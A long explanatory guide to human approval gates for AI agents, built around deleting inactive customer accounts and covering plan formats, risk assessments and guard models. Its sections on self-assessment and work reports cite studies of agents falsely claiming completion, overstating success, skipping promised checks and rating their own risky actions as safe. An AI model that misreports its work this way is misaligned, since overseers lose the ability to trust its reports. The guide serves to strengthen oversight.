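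Official guidance agrees that a person should approve permanent deletions. IMDA recommends approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions such as permanently deleting data, unusual behaviour, and anything the user has asked to be consulted about, such as purchases above a certain amount. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies, recommends that a person approve actions "where the cost of error is high", including the deletion of critical records, as quoted by Cybersecurity Dive. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government bodies to have people review results at key stages and intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

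There is less agreement about minor changes. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests in *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* that agents read data freely, get one person's approval for low-risk changes, and need stricter approval for deletions, payments and messages to outsiders. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends leaving low-risk, reversible actions to automated rules and reserving human approval for actions that are irreversible, high-impact, external, unfamiliar or uncertain. The second policy fits the evidence on permission prompts better, and AWS itself warns that sending every action to a person leads to rubber-stamping.

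No list will cover everything an agent might do, so the rules also need a default. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a simple arrangement in which a program checks each action against a list of forbidden actions, then against a list of permitted ones, and sends anything on neither list to a person. If the gym-booking assistant had worked this way, its request to remove another customer from the waiting list would probably have gone to its user.

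Some actions may be too dangerous for an agent to take, even with an approval gate. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. An agent handles the safest 60% of requests by itself, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For the next 30%, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and security changes. Under a policy like this, the agent could still investigate the inactive accounts and write the plan, but a person would delete them.

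The agent should not decide which actions need approval. CyberScoop reports that the guidance from ASD and its partners explicitly gives that decision to the people who design the system. AWS adds that a language model that reads the same hostile text as the agent could be tricked into rating a dangerous action as safe, so the final decision should follow fixed rules.

Leaving the decision to each user is also risky. Wu and colleagues asked developers how much independence they gave agents in 11 kinds of work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between kinds of work explained about 2%. Without a shared policy, whether a deletion gets a careful review may therefore depend mostly on who is using the agent. Wu and colleagues advise teams to agree on the rules.

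### When an approved plan needs a new decision

A reviewer approves a plan based on what they know at the time. If the work turns out differently than expected, that approval may no longer be a good reason to continue. Teams can prepare for this by deciding in advance which conditions make the agent stop and ask for approval again. Three conditions are useful in most tasks: the agent departs from the plan, exceeds its budget, or finds information the reviewer did not have.

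Wu and colleagues found that developers were more likely to want check-ins for problems they had already run into. Among those who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they asked, 59% wanted a check-in when the agent departed from its original plan, compared with 34% of the others. Among those who had stepped in because an agent used too much time or money, 63% wanted a check-in when it used more than expected, compared with 20% of the others. They found no such link for risky commands. A team that chooses its check-ins only from past problems may therefore overlook rare but disastrous ones.

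A departure from the plan is easiest to detect when the plan contains something a program can compare, such as a list of accounts or files. The check should allow some small departures. For example, a few customers may log in between the approval and the deletion, and so no longer be inactive. Taking their accounts off the list is safe and needs no new decision, but adding even one account needs a new decision.

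A budget can limit time, money or the number of actions. An overrun often means that the agent has misunderstood something or is repeating a failed attempt, though it may seem less serious than a wrong deletion. Macedo recommends a spending limit and a second rule that stops the agent after several rounds without progress. The agent should then report that it is stuck or out of budget, and never describe either as success. A reviewer who extends the budget without asking why it ran out loses most of the benefit of setting one.

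New information is the hardest condition to write down because nobody knows in advance what the agent will find. Naming the facts on which the approval depends helps. For the deletion, these might be that there are about 40,000 accounts, that no other table records anything of value for them, and that the backup works. If the agent learns that any of these is false, it must stop. IMDA's category of unusual behaviour can cover some of what this list misses. In one of IMDA's examples, Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, can ask for approval again when a command resembles one the user has already allowed but looks more dangerous.

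Too many of these conditions would bring back the constant prompts that gates are meant to replace. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) analysed posts by users of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Checks before or after a run caused them little trouble, and one user's only rule was that nothing went out without a person's approval. Users complained when the agent asked again about a step they had already approved, or when the question appeared somewhere they couldn't answer it. People who post about an agent may not be typical users, but others plausibly have the same complaints. When a gate reopens, the request should cover only what has changed, and the rest of the plan should keep its approval.

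### The gates for the account deletion

The table shows the four steps applied to the deletion, assuming that the agent has read-only access to the production database until the deletion begins and can repeat any earlier stage within an hour.

| Stage | What nobody could undo afterwards | Work wasted if an error comes to light later | Gate at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Nothing | Some queries and the plan | No, but the agent asks if the definition of "inactive" is unclear |
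| Planning | Nothing | The trial | Yes |
| Trial on a copy | Nothing in production | Very little | Yes, always |
| Deletion of the first 400 accounts | Those accounts, unless a backup works | Restoring or repaying up to 400 customers | Yes |
| Deletion of the other 39,600 | All the accounts, unless a backup works | Restoring or repaying all the customers affected | Too late to prevent harm |

Saving rework is a weak reason for any of these gates because the agent can redo the early stages so quickly. The gate after planning is mainly meant to prevent harm. It lets someone from finance object while the plan is still easy to change and nobody is waiting to carry it out.

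The gate after the trial is the last one before any customer loses anything. A second review there is still worth its cost after a good review of the plan. If the first reviewer stops half the serious errors, the chance of one in an approved plan falls from 5% to about 2.5%. With $120,000 at stake, a $30 second review then has to catch only about 1% of the remaining errors to cover its cost. But those are the errors the first reviewer couldn't see, so the same person reviewing the same plan again might catch none of them. The second review needs new evidence, such as the results of the trial, or a reviewer who knows something the first one didn't.

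Deleting 400 accounts first limits the damage if both reviewers miss the prepaid credit. If 600 of the 40,000 accounts hold credit, a random batch of 400 would include about six of them, with $1,200 in credit between them. The chance that it would include none is about 0.2%. The company could easily repay six customers, but it would have to check for lost credit before deleting more accounts, for instance by having finance compare the total credit owed to customers before and after the batch. If it checked only for technical errors, it would learn no more than it did from the trial.

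If the company keeps a working backup for 30 days, the deletion becomes final only when the backup expires. The company should schedule one more decision shortly before that date, when any customers who have noticed money missing will have had several weeks to complain.

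## Writing a plan that a reviewer can check

Someone from finance can object to the account deletion at the gate after planning, provided that the plan contains something they can recognise as wrong. If the plan is only "delete inactive accounts", they have nothing to object to. If it includes every database command and all 40,000 account numbers, they will probably never reach the part that matters.

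A full plan must cover every action that changes something and every belief that would alter the decision if it were false, and it must put these where a hurried reader will find them. The agent carrying out the plan needs much more detail, including exact commands and file names, so most of a complete plan may be useless to the person approving it. Felder and colleagues built a review tool, Waypoint, to serve both readers with one document.

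### How people read plans

Felder and colleagues based the design on interviews with ten software practitioners. Six of them skimmed or hurried through plans. One of the six spent less than five minutes on a plan and then inspected the resulting code line by line. Another read at most one page before accepting, and later found that a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes during deployment. Five of the ten had accepted plans they did not fully understand.

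Practitioners often checked whether the agent had understood the request rather than whether its proposal would work. The deletion plan would easily pass that check, since it does exactly what the user asked. A plan can read well without any sign that the agent has missed a restriction. One practitioner described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network did not allow. The agent had not taken into account the restriction, which was documented deep in another team's wiki. Another practitioner said that some restrictions existed only in someone's head.

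Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found related habits in interviews with 17 developers. Several judged finished work largely by its plan and assumed the agent had done what it proposed. Some also deferred to the agent where they knew least. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". Twelve of the 17 worked for the same company, so these habits may be more or less common elsewhere.

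### What belongs in the plan

A Waypoint plan is a text file that the agent writes and stores with the project. It opens with the expected result and a list of what the plan excludes. The list helps because people rarely notice when a plan omits something they took for granted. Someone who assumed that the account deletion would also remove customers' details from the mailing list will see from the list that it won't.

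The agent then lists the code, documents and outside systems it inspected, and those it could not reach. This is how Waypoint addresses the restriction hidden in the wiki. Even a reviewer who can't read a database query can see from the list whether the agent opened the relevant document.

The plan should also name relevant sources that the agent could have read but didn't. In the deletion case, the table that records prepaid credit was one of these, so a list of unreachable sources would not include it. Agents can misreport what they have read, so it is safer to have a program use the record of tool calls to list the sources they read.

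After the sources come the assumptions, each marked with one of four kinds of support:

- The agent saw evidence in the project's own files, and names the place.
- A named outside source makes the claim.
- A check later in the plan will test it.
- Nothing supports it.

If the project's files don't support an assumption, the agent must either point to the check that will test it or state what happens if it is false. After finishing the draft, the agent rereads it to find any assumptions it didn't state.

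That search will miss some assumptions. An agent that has never thought of prepaid credit won't write "none of these accounts holds prepaid credit". It is more likely to notice the broader assumption in the request, that a customer who doesn't log in is no longer a customer. Broad assumptions are worth writing down because a reviewer can point out exceptions the agent didn't know about.

Waypoint also separates important decisions from routine steps. For each important decision, the agent gives its choice, the reason, and the alternatives it rejected. It flags choices that depart from the request or from how the existing code works, and high-stakes choices such as a change to a security boundary. The rejected alternatives are especially helpful to people without technical knowledge. Someone who could not have designed the deletion may still prefer closing the accounts to erasing them once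 they know both are possible.

Every phase of the plan ends with pass-or-fail checks. One practitioner had seen an agent explain a requirement correctly and then leave it out of the code, and checks make such omissions easier to find. If a program can decide the check, the agent names the command to run and the expected result. If only a person can decide, the agent marks the check as needing a person and has instructions not to tick it off. Each check has to test what the reviewer cares about, because a check like "The database has 40,000 fewer accounts" would pass even if the agent deleted the wrong ones.

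The remaining material, such as command listings and file-by-file edits, goes into collapsed sections that the reader can open. The agent links to existing code instead of copying it into the plan. One practitioner had struggled with plans that ran to hundreds of lines in a terminal window, and this layout shortens the visible part without removing anything the agent will need. But the agent chooses what to collapse, so a team should insist that any irreversible step stays visible.

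Labels can also help a reviewer find such steps. *AgentClick* (Zhuang, Xing and Zhang, 2026) describes a tool that shows each step as a card labelled by type, such as file operation or code execution. The paper demonstrates the tool on sample tasks but does not test whether it helps reviewers find problems faster.

The right level of detail for each step is harder to specify. A developer in the study by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent working from that plan may write code that stops at T without asking how long the break should last. A reasonable rule is to add detail wherever two competent people could read the same step and do things with different consequences. "Delete accounts with no recent login" needs more detail because "recent" could mean within six months or 24, and a login through the phone app might or might not count.

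### A one-page plan for the account deletion

In this version of the plan, the points most likely to change the decision come first.

> **Delete inactive customer accounts: plan, version 1**
>
> **Result:** The customer database no longer contains the 40,000 accounts with no login for 24 months.
>
> **Hard to undo:** Phases 2 and 3 delete live accounts. If assumption 2 is true, the company can restore them for 30 days, but not after that.
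>
> **Assumptions**
> 1. No login means no active customer. **UNSUPPORTED:** this comes from the wording of the request. If it is false, the company will delete people who still use or pay for its service.
> 2. The backup can restore deleted accounts. **TO BE TESTED** in phase 1.
> 3. Company policy allows deletion after 24 months. **NAMED SOURCE:** data retention policy, section 4.
> 4. The login history includes the phone app. **SEEN:** the history has entries from both the app and the website.
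>
> **Sources**
> - Read: accounts table, login history, data retention policy.
> - Not read: all other tables in the customer database, including billing.
> - Could not be accessed: the backup system.
>
> **Not included:** Staff accounts, the mailing list, and customer data held by other companies.
>
> **Decisions**
> - Erase the accounts instead of closing them and keeping the records for a year, because the request was to delete.
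> - Start with 400 accounts chosen at random, because if all 40,000 were deleted at once, any mistake would affect every account.
>
> **Phases and checks**
> 1. Test the deletion on a copy. Check that the listed accounts disappear and no others change. The database team restores 100 of them from the backup. *A person decides whether to continue.*
> 2. Delete 400 accounts. Check that those accounts disappear and no others change. *A person decides whether any customer has lost something.*
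> 3. Delete the other 39,600, with the same checks as in phase 2.
> 4. On day 28, *a person decides whether the backup may expire.*
>
> **Details (closed):** list of accounts, deletion commands, queries already run.

The page doesn't mention prepaid credit, because the agent doesn't know about it. Someone from finance has two good chances to think of it, when reading assumption 1 and when seeing that the billing tables are unread. Even a reviewer who has never heard of prepaid credit could tell the agent to read those tables before going further. The agent would then probably find the 600 accounts, and version 2 could leave them out and make finance's comparison of total credit one of its checks. The page doesn't state how likely or serious each problem is, because that belongs in the risk assessment.

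In Waypoint, an assumption counts as accepted unless the reviewer rejects it. Felder and colleagues chose this because people might click through a series of compulsory confirmations without reading them. But a reviewer who never looks at assumption 1 has still accepted it. If a plan has only one or two unsupported assumptions, a team could require an answer to each before an irreversible action.

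### Waypoint compared with ordinary plan modes

Felder and colleagues tested Waypoint with 16 people, mostly developers with five years of experience or less. Each planned two new features for Karakeep, an open-source bookmark manager none of them had worked on. One was a trash folder for deleted bookmarks, and the other let users arrange bookmarks by hand. Everyone used Waypoint for one feature and an ordinary plan mode for the other, in varying order. Half worked with Claude Code and half with Codex. Participants revised each plan until they thought an agent could carry it out reliably without help, and then accepted it. The researchers later had agents implement all 32 accepted plans.

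Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the ordinary plan modes, including the time agents spent on revisions. Reviewers sent plans back equally often, 21 times in each condition, but had more to say with Waypoint. Felder and colleagues counted each separate request, question or approval:

| What the reviewer's comment concerned | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
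|---|---|---|
| Tests, checks or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| What the software should do | 15 | 7 |
| How to build it | 6 | 7 |
| A question about the plan | 17 | 11 |
| More detail | 8 | 3 |
| Layout or form of the plan | 7 | 12 |
| How the agent or session should proceed | 2 | 8 |
| Approval of a particular passage | 8 | 0 |
| **Total** | **83** | **54** |

With Waypoint, reviewers spent less of their effort on making the plan readable and more on what the software should do and how to tell whether it worked. Comments on those last two subjects rose by a factor of 2.7, from 13 to 35, while review time rose by a factor of 2.2. Much of the increase may therefore have come from the longer review, though people may have kept reading because of the format. Reviewers were still selective, and in seven of the 32 sessions they made no comment in any of these categories.

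Participants' understanding, however, did not differ significantly between the two conditions, as measured by three questions they answered from memory after each session. Yet 15 of the 16 said that Waypoint had given them a better understanding of what the agent would do. Participants were also more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan without further changes, with an average rating of 3.88 out of 5, compared with 3.38 in the other condition.

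The format would be worrying if it made people more confident without helping them understand more. The quiz can't show whether this happened, because only one of its three questions was about the plan (the other two were about the existing code) and 16 people are too few to reveal a modest difference. The researchers also didn't plant serious flaws in the plans, so the study doesn't measure how often reviewers catch them.

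### What happened to the reviewers' requests

All 32 implementations passed every test of the behaviour that the feature descriptions required, and so did 16 more that agents wrote without a plan. The tests therefore provide no evidence that planning or review improved the code. They also did not cover the user interface. One implementation from an ordinary plan passed them all even though the agent wrote only the server code and left out the planned changes to the website and phone app.

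Felder and colleagues also checked whether agents carried out the requests that reviewers had added to the plans. They searched the code and the record of the agent's actions for each request about behaviour, construction or testing that had reached an accepted plan. With Waypoint, agents fulfilled 31 of 33 such requests (94%), compared with 11 of 18 (61%) with the ordinary plan modes.

Six of the seven requests that agents failed to fulfil in the ordinary modes concerned tests, final verification or working in small increments. In one case, a reviewer asked the agent to finish by comparing its work with every requirement in the feature description, and the agent added this step to the plan but never did it. With Waypoint, one of the two failures was more visible to users, because the agent built the server side of a restore function but not the requested interface for it.

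The format of the plan may not explain the difference. Waypoint also instructed the implementing agent to work through the checks and attach evidence to each one, which is work that agents skipped in the ordinary modes. The requests came from only 13 people, and the two sets differed in content as well as size. The result supports using Waypoint as a whole, but it can't show which part to copy.

The 16 Waypoint plans contained 210 checks. Agents marked 161 as complete and attached evidence. The other 49, about three per plan, still needed a person. A team that adopts this format needs to set aside time for those checks after approval, and perhaps to recheck some of the agents' evidence.

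Implementation with Waypoint took 21.7 minutes on average, compared with 15.0 without it, and cost $4.15 instead of $3.29. For most teams, the ten extra minutes of a person's time will matter more than the 86 cents. In the account deletion, errors would cost an average of $6,000 per plan without a review, so if ten more minutes of reading cost $15, the reading would pay for itself by raising the catch rate by a quarter of a percentage point. It probably wouldn't for a small repair to code that someone will inspect anyway. Fourteen of the 16 participants said Waypoint made them more confident about large or risky changes, and one who would use it for a new feature preferred the faster plan mode for a small bug fix.

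### When people and agents edit the plan together

Reviewers can comment on a plan and let the agent revise it, or they can edit the plan themselves. Direct editing is older than the current plan modes. Kazemitabaar, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition*, built two versions of a data analysis tool in which users could edit the AI's assumptions. One showed the assumptions and code for each step in turn. The other was closer to an approval gate after planning, because it showed the assumptions for the entire task, then an editable plan, then the code.

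Cocoa, a research assistant built into a document editor, lets users divide the work with an agent. The agent proposes a list of steps, and the user can rewrite, add or delete steps and assign each one to the agent or to themselves. The agent waits when it reaches a step assigned to the user. Feng, Pu and colleagues (*Cocoa*, 2024) compared this with an ordinary chat window in a study of 16 researchers. Participants found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3, and about as easy to use. They accepted most steps as proposed, editing 28 of 86 and reassigning 15.

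In that study, most of the researchers gave all the steps to the agent, some out of curiosity and at least one for lack of time. When seven of them used Cocoa for a week on their own projects, they kept more steps for themselves, particularly those that needed judgement. The plan for the account deletion could divide the work in the same way, with a step that only finance can complete, such as "confirm that the company owes these customers nothing". That is more dependable than hoping a reviewer will think to ask, although somebody still has to think of adding the step.

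Cocoa's plans can change while the work is under way, because researchers often don't know what they want next until they have seen the previous result. This complicates approval, since the steps may change after someone has accepted the plan. Microsoft's prototype Magentic-UI makes it clearer which plan the user has approved. Users can edit the steps directly or describe a change in a message, and the agent keeps showing them updated plans until they press "Accept". If the agent needs a new plan partway through, it has to ask for approval again.

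Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) watched 12 people use their agent system, Magentic-UI, to order a pizza, collect recipes and compare aquarium ticket prices. Seven edited plans before work began, usually to add personal preferences. Three were disappointed that the agent did not take up their changes. Five complained that the plans were wordy or packed several ideas into one step. Combining ideas in this way makes it hard to accept one and refuse another. Three found it excessive to have to approve a plan just after requesting a change to it. Showing only what changed in the revised plan would let the user quickly confirm that the agent made the requested change and no others.

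An agent that rewrites a whole plan in response to one comment may also change parts the comment didn't address, but limiting it to the passage in question can produce a worse plan. In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System*, He, Kim and colleagues (2026) damaged working plans for arithmetic problems, had a language model repair them from written feedback, and carried out the results. Plans that the model rewrote as a whole gave the right answer 84% of the time. The figure was 55% when the model could see and change only the selected part, and 66% when it could see the whole plan but change only that part. In a wider test on 1,150 damaged plans, the local repairs nearly always connected to the steps around them, but for most kinds of repair, the plan's structure ended up less like the working original than it did after a full rewrite. After any change, an agent should therefore reread the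 entire plan for consistency and show the reviewer everything that changed.

Reviewers may not need to edit plans directly very often. In the Waypoint study, they left 56 comments on particular passages, changed eight checks, and edited the text only twice. Even if people like being able to edit plans, doing so may not make the plans better. The essential feature of an approval gate is a way to attach an objection to the exact assumption or step it concerns.

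### When a short summary is enough

A reviewer's preference for a short plan is poor evidence that the plan is good enough. Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*, had 126 people solve multi-step maths and trivia problems using plans written by language models. For each problem, people chose which of two plans they expected to be more helpful, then worked with one of the two, picked at random. Brevity strongly predicted which plan people preferred, but not which plan helped them solve the problem faster and more accurately. Overall, their preferences predicted the more helpful plan only slightly better than chance.

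Balepur and colleagues also examined 129 cases in which people preferred the less helpful plan. They concluded that these people had overlooked unexpected flaws or been drawn to steps that only looked good. The people were following the plans, not approving them for an agent, but a reviewer who only glances at a plan could easily make the same mistakes.

A plan can be a few sentences long when a mistake would be easy to reverse and someone will look at the result before anyone depends on it. The trial on a copy of the customer database meets both conditions. Its plan could be "Run the deletion on a copy and report which accounts disappear," which is nearly everything the reviewer needs to know, provided the copy is separate from the live system.

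A short plan also suits exploratory work, where the later steps depend on what the agent finds. Some researchers who used Cocoa for brainstorming preferred to plan one step at a time, but they appreciated a full plan for predictable work such as a literature review. If the agent can plan only the first step, the approval should cover only that step.

For the deletion in production, a summary can introduce the full plan but can't replace it. The summary should name the irreversible steps and any unsupported assumptions, even if that leaves little room for the rest. "Deletes 40,000 inactive accounts after a successful trial" would be accurate but would omit the assumption that finance needs to question.

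## Writing the risk assessment

A risk assessment goes beyond the agent's planned steps to describe what happens if the plan is wrong. A traveller might ask an agent to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next departure. The plan "Cancel the flight, then book the next one" covers every step, but if the next flight is full, the traveller has no reservation. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tested 17 language models as agents, describes leading models that cancelled first, found no suitable seat, and then told the user that the rebooking had failed. Anyone who had written down what would happen if the booking failed would probably have checked for seats before cancelling.

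Plans need a risk assessment even when the agent is good at planning. *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026) tested 23 models on plans for household robots. GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, had the best safety record, yet nearly one in five of its workable plans led to danger. In one example, a kitchen robot adds salt to a dish without checking how salty it already is. The account deletion plan has the same kind of fault, because every step would work but 600 customers would lose money.

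### What the reviewer needs to know

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* recommends that a review request include an impact assessment, along with the action, the agent's reasoning and the history of the work. It doesn't spell out what the impact assessment should contain. These nine entries cover most tasks:

| Entry | What it should tell the reviewer | Best source |
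|---|---|---|
| Harm | What could go wrong, and who would suffer | A specialist |
| Number affected | How many people or records, and how someone counted them | A program |
| Likelihood | How often this has happened before, or that there is no record | Logs of similar tasks |
| Severity | The loss in money, time or injury if it happens | A specialist |
| Reversibility | What someone could restore, who could do it, and how long it would take | A test of the restore |
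| Detection | What would reveal the failure, and how soon | A specialist |
| Safeguards | What would prevent or limit the harm, and whether anyone has tested it | Results of those tests |
| Remaining risk | What could still happen if the safeguards work | A specialist |
| Unknowns | What nobody has checked | Everyone involved |

The agent can draft all nine, but most of them should rest on something other than the agent's word.

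The entry on harm should name the people who would suffer, because they are often not the people giving approval. The team that wants a smaller database loses nothing if a customer's credit disappears. The entry on likelihood is more useful with a figure than with the word "unlikely", which one reader may take to mean one in ten and another one in a thousand. "Three of our last 60 bulk deletions removed a record that someone needed" gives a rate of 5% and lets the reviewer ask whether those deletions resembled the proposed one.

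Detection and reversibility depend on each other. A backup that lasts 30 days is useful only if somebody notices the mistake in that time, and customers who haven't logged in for two years are unlikely to notice quickly that their credit has gone.

### When a backup is not enough

"We have a backup" sounds like a complete answer to the question of reversibility, but it usually isn't. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five classes by how far someone can reverse them. They set three conditions for restoring things exactly:

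- Someone has recorded the earlier state in full.
- Whoever is responsible for the action can already put that state back without another person's help.
- Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

The backup in the deletion case may meet the first condition. It fails the second if the agent's user has to wait for the database team, so the assessment should include who can restore the accounts and how long that takes. The third condition matters if deleting an account automatically sends the customer a closure notice, because restoring the account won't unsend the notice. A backup also doesn't help if an agent sends a customer list to the wrong person.

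Restoring data can also do harm. Waghmare and Sufi ran experiments in which somebody else edited a file after the agent had changed it. Putting back the saved copy recovered the original text but erased the later edits. Merging the versions preserved the later edits when they were in a different paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved. If the company restored its entire customer database a week after the deletion, it would lose a week of orders and new accounts. The assessment should therefore state whether the team can restore only the deleted accounts.

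A risk assessment should include a separate entry for severity even when someone can undo the harm, because the harm can still matter before it is undone. For example, a customer whose account is restored after three days may have needed it in the meantime.

Reversibility is also harder to rate than it looks. With help from an AI, Sufi rated 148 tools that agents use and agreed with the project's draft ratings on only 75. Some of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Writing those assumptions next to the rating lets the reviewer correct them.

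### How well agents judge their own plans

The agent that wrote the plan has read more about the task than anyone else, which makes it a convenient author for the first draft of the assessment. It is a poor source for how likely the plan is to succeed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked models to estimate whether agents built on the same model would complete 100 programming tasks. After inspecting the finished work, all three models were far too optimistic:

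| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

An approval gate after planning has to rely on estimates made before the work starts, and these were not much better. Gemini's estimates of its chance of success averaged 99%. Claude's estimates were the most informative. They were higher for a task that succeeded than for one that failed about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

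Other tests had similar results. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), every model overestimated its success on 1,140 short programming tasks, although most could tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones better than chance. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that models overestimated their success by 13 to 41 percentage points when asked before they started command-line tasks. A team might reasonably use such estimates to decide which of ten plans to read first, but it shouldn't copy "95% confident" into the entry for likelihood. Success in these tests also means completing the task, not avoiding harm, and an agent that deleted all 40,000 accounts would have completed its task.

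The wording of the question makes some difference. When Kaddour and colleagues told another set of agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate, overconfidence fell by up to 15 points. In one case, an agent that simply reviewed a one-line fix gave it an 85% chance of being right. An agent told to find problems noticed that a later part of the program would still leave out the new information, and gave the fix 25%; it did fail. For GPT, however, the bug hunt lowered estimates for good and bad work about equally, so the model was no better at telling them apart. Estimates from Claude and Gemini fell more for bad work than for good, though that difference could be chance.

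Where the question comes in the conversation also affects the answer. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models and found that they tended to rate an action as safer or more correct when it appeared as their own earlier in the conversation than when they rated it in a new one. In a simulated office, a Claude model sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, and at 0 when the leak was in its own earlier turn. Merely telling a model that it had written something did not produce this bias, and giving it more room to reason did not reliably remove it.

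A team should therefore ask for the assessment in a new session and provide the plan and the evidence, but not the conversation that produced them. This won't fix overconfidence in general. The agents in the study by Kaddour and colleagues judged the work from a separate session and were still wrong by 34 to 55 points.

### Whether to believe an agent's account of its checks

An assessment may also contain statements about work already done, such as "I tested the backup". *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim was false or went beyond what the records supported. The paper also classified 339 claims that agents had retracted after a user challenged them, and 69% of these overstated the success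 of the work.

Reports also leave out a great deal. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed 5,851 programming sessions and found that an agent's final report referred to about one action in eleven. Any summary omits most of the detail, so a reviewer can't conclude that an action didn't happen just because the report doesn't mention it. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan rather than the work it had done.

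Bad news from an agent seems more reliable than good news. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which had coding agents build other agents, nine of the final reports conflicted with the record, and all nine claimed that the work was complete. None of the 21 reports of failure or partial completion conflicted with it. A reviewer can probably take an agent's word that a backup test failed, but should see the test's output if the agent writes that it passed.

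A passing test may not be enough if the agent also wrote the test. *FeatureArc* (2026) gave agents a series of changes to make to the same software. When a stage ended with the agent's own tests passing, the work passed the researchers' hidden tests only 53% of the time.

Outright false claims of completion may be less common than these figures suggest. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent set-ups small programming jobs that each offered a tempting shortcut. In 12 runs, most set-ups never reported a job as done after taking the shortcut. The jobs were short and the projects small, though, and Yang and colleagues counted any unsupported claim in a report, however minor.

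A program can do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the agent's records. On 419 reports, it scored 93% on a measure that gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful reports. The same model scored about 13 points lower when given a one-sentence request to look for unfaithful claims. A team could run a similar detector on the risk assessment before the reviewer sees it.

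### What a second model catches

A second model can review the plan. Del Rosario and colleagues advise giving an automated verifier a different prompt, persona or model from the planner's so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes.

Huang, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data*, tested how well models judge complete plans before an agent carries them out. They had language models write ordinary plans and then insert a risk into some of them, for instance by changing one step or diverting the plan to a harmful end. Human reviewers discarded unconvincing examples, which left 1,001 harmless plans and 671 risky ones. Huang and colleagues report each model's overall accuracy and the share of risky plans it caught, from which it is possible to calculate the false alarms:

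| Model | Risky plans missed | Harmless plans flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 95% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 31% |
| Safiron | 3% | 7% |

GPT-5 flagged nearly every plan, so it caught nearly all the risky ones. Safiron, a small model that Huang and colleagues trained for this job, did far better, but the risks in its training plans were inserted in the same four ways as those in the test. It may do worse on mistakes that arise naturally. When Safiron correctly flagged a plan, it named the right type of risk only 65% of the time, so a reviewer who trusted the warning could look for the wrong problem.

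False alarms matter more in ordinary work, where most plans are sound. If 50 of 1,000 plans had a serious flaw, Safiron's error rates would produce about 49 correct warnings and 64 false ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's would produce about 40 correct warnings and 470 false ones, and few reviewers would keep reading its warnings carefully. Newer general models may have a better balance of missed flaws and false alarms, but a team should measure both before using one.

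*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested somewhat newer models on single actions at a computer. Each model was given the user's request, the current screen and the proposed action, and had to label the action as allowed, unrelated or unsafe. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 80% of 324 actions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified only 48% of the unsafe actions and flagged about a quarter of 49 ordinary ones.

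All the models had trouble when the danger came from the environment rather than the request. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history, but the browser's history also contains other entries that the agent should keep. Deleting the whole history would remove those too. On actions from tasks like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 43% to 57%. When Gemini checked an agent's actions throughout 45 such tasks, the number the agent completed unsafely fell only from 17 to 15.

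The prepaid credit is a danger of this kind, so a second model that reads only the request and the plan can at most flag that an account might contain something else.

Some evidence supports giving the model the whole plan and training it for the task. *PlanGuard* (2026), a guard for household robots that reads complete plans, scored 13 to 18 points higher than a guard that judged each step separately, on a measure that combines misses and false alarms. The guards were different models, so seeing the whole plan may explain only part of the gap. In a test of web agents described by Scale AI, leading general models blocked fewer than 60% of high-risk actions, while training on examples raised a small model's rate from 20% to 76%.

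Agreement among several models offers limited reassurance. Before any work began, the three models tested by Kaddour and colleagues agreed in 87% of cases on whether the agent would succeed, but they were right in only 13% of those cases. When they had to look for faults, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. A second model is more useful for raising questions about a plan than for approving it.

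### What a dry run can find

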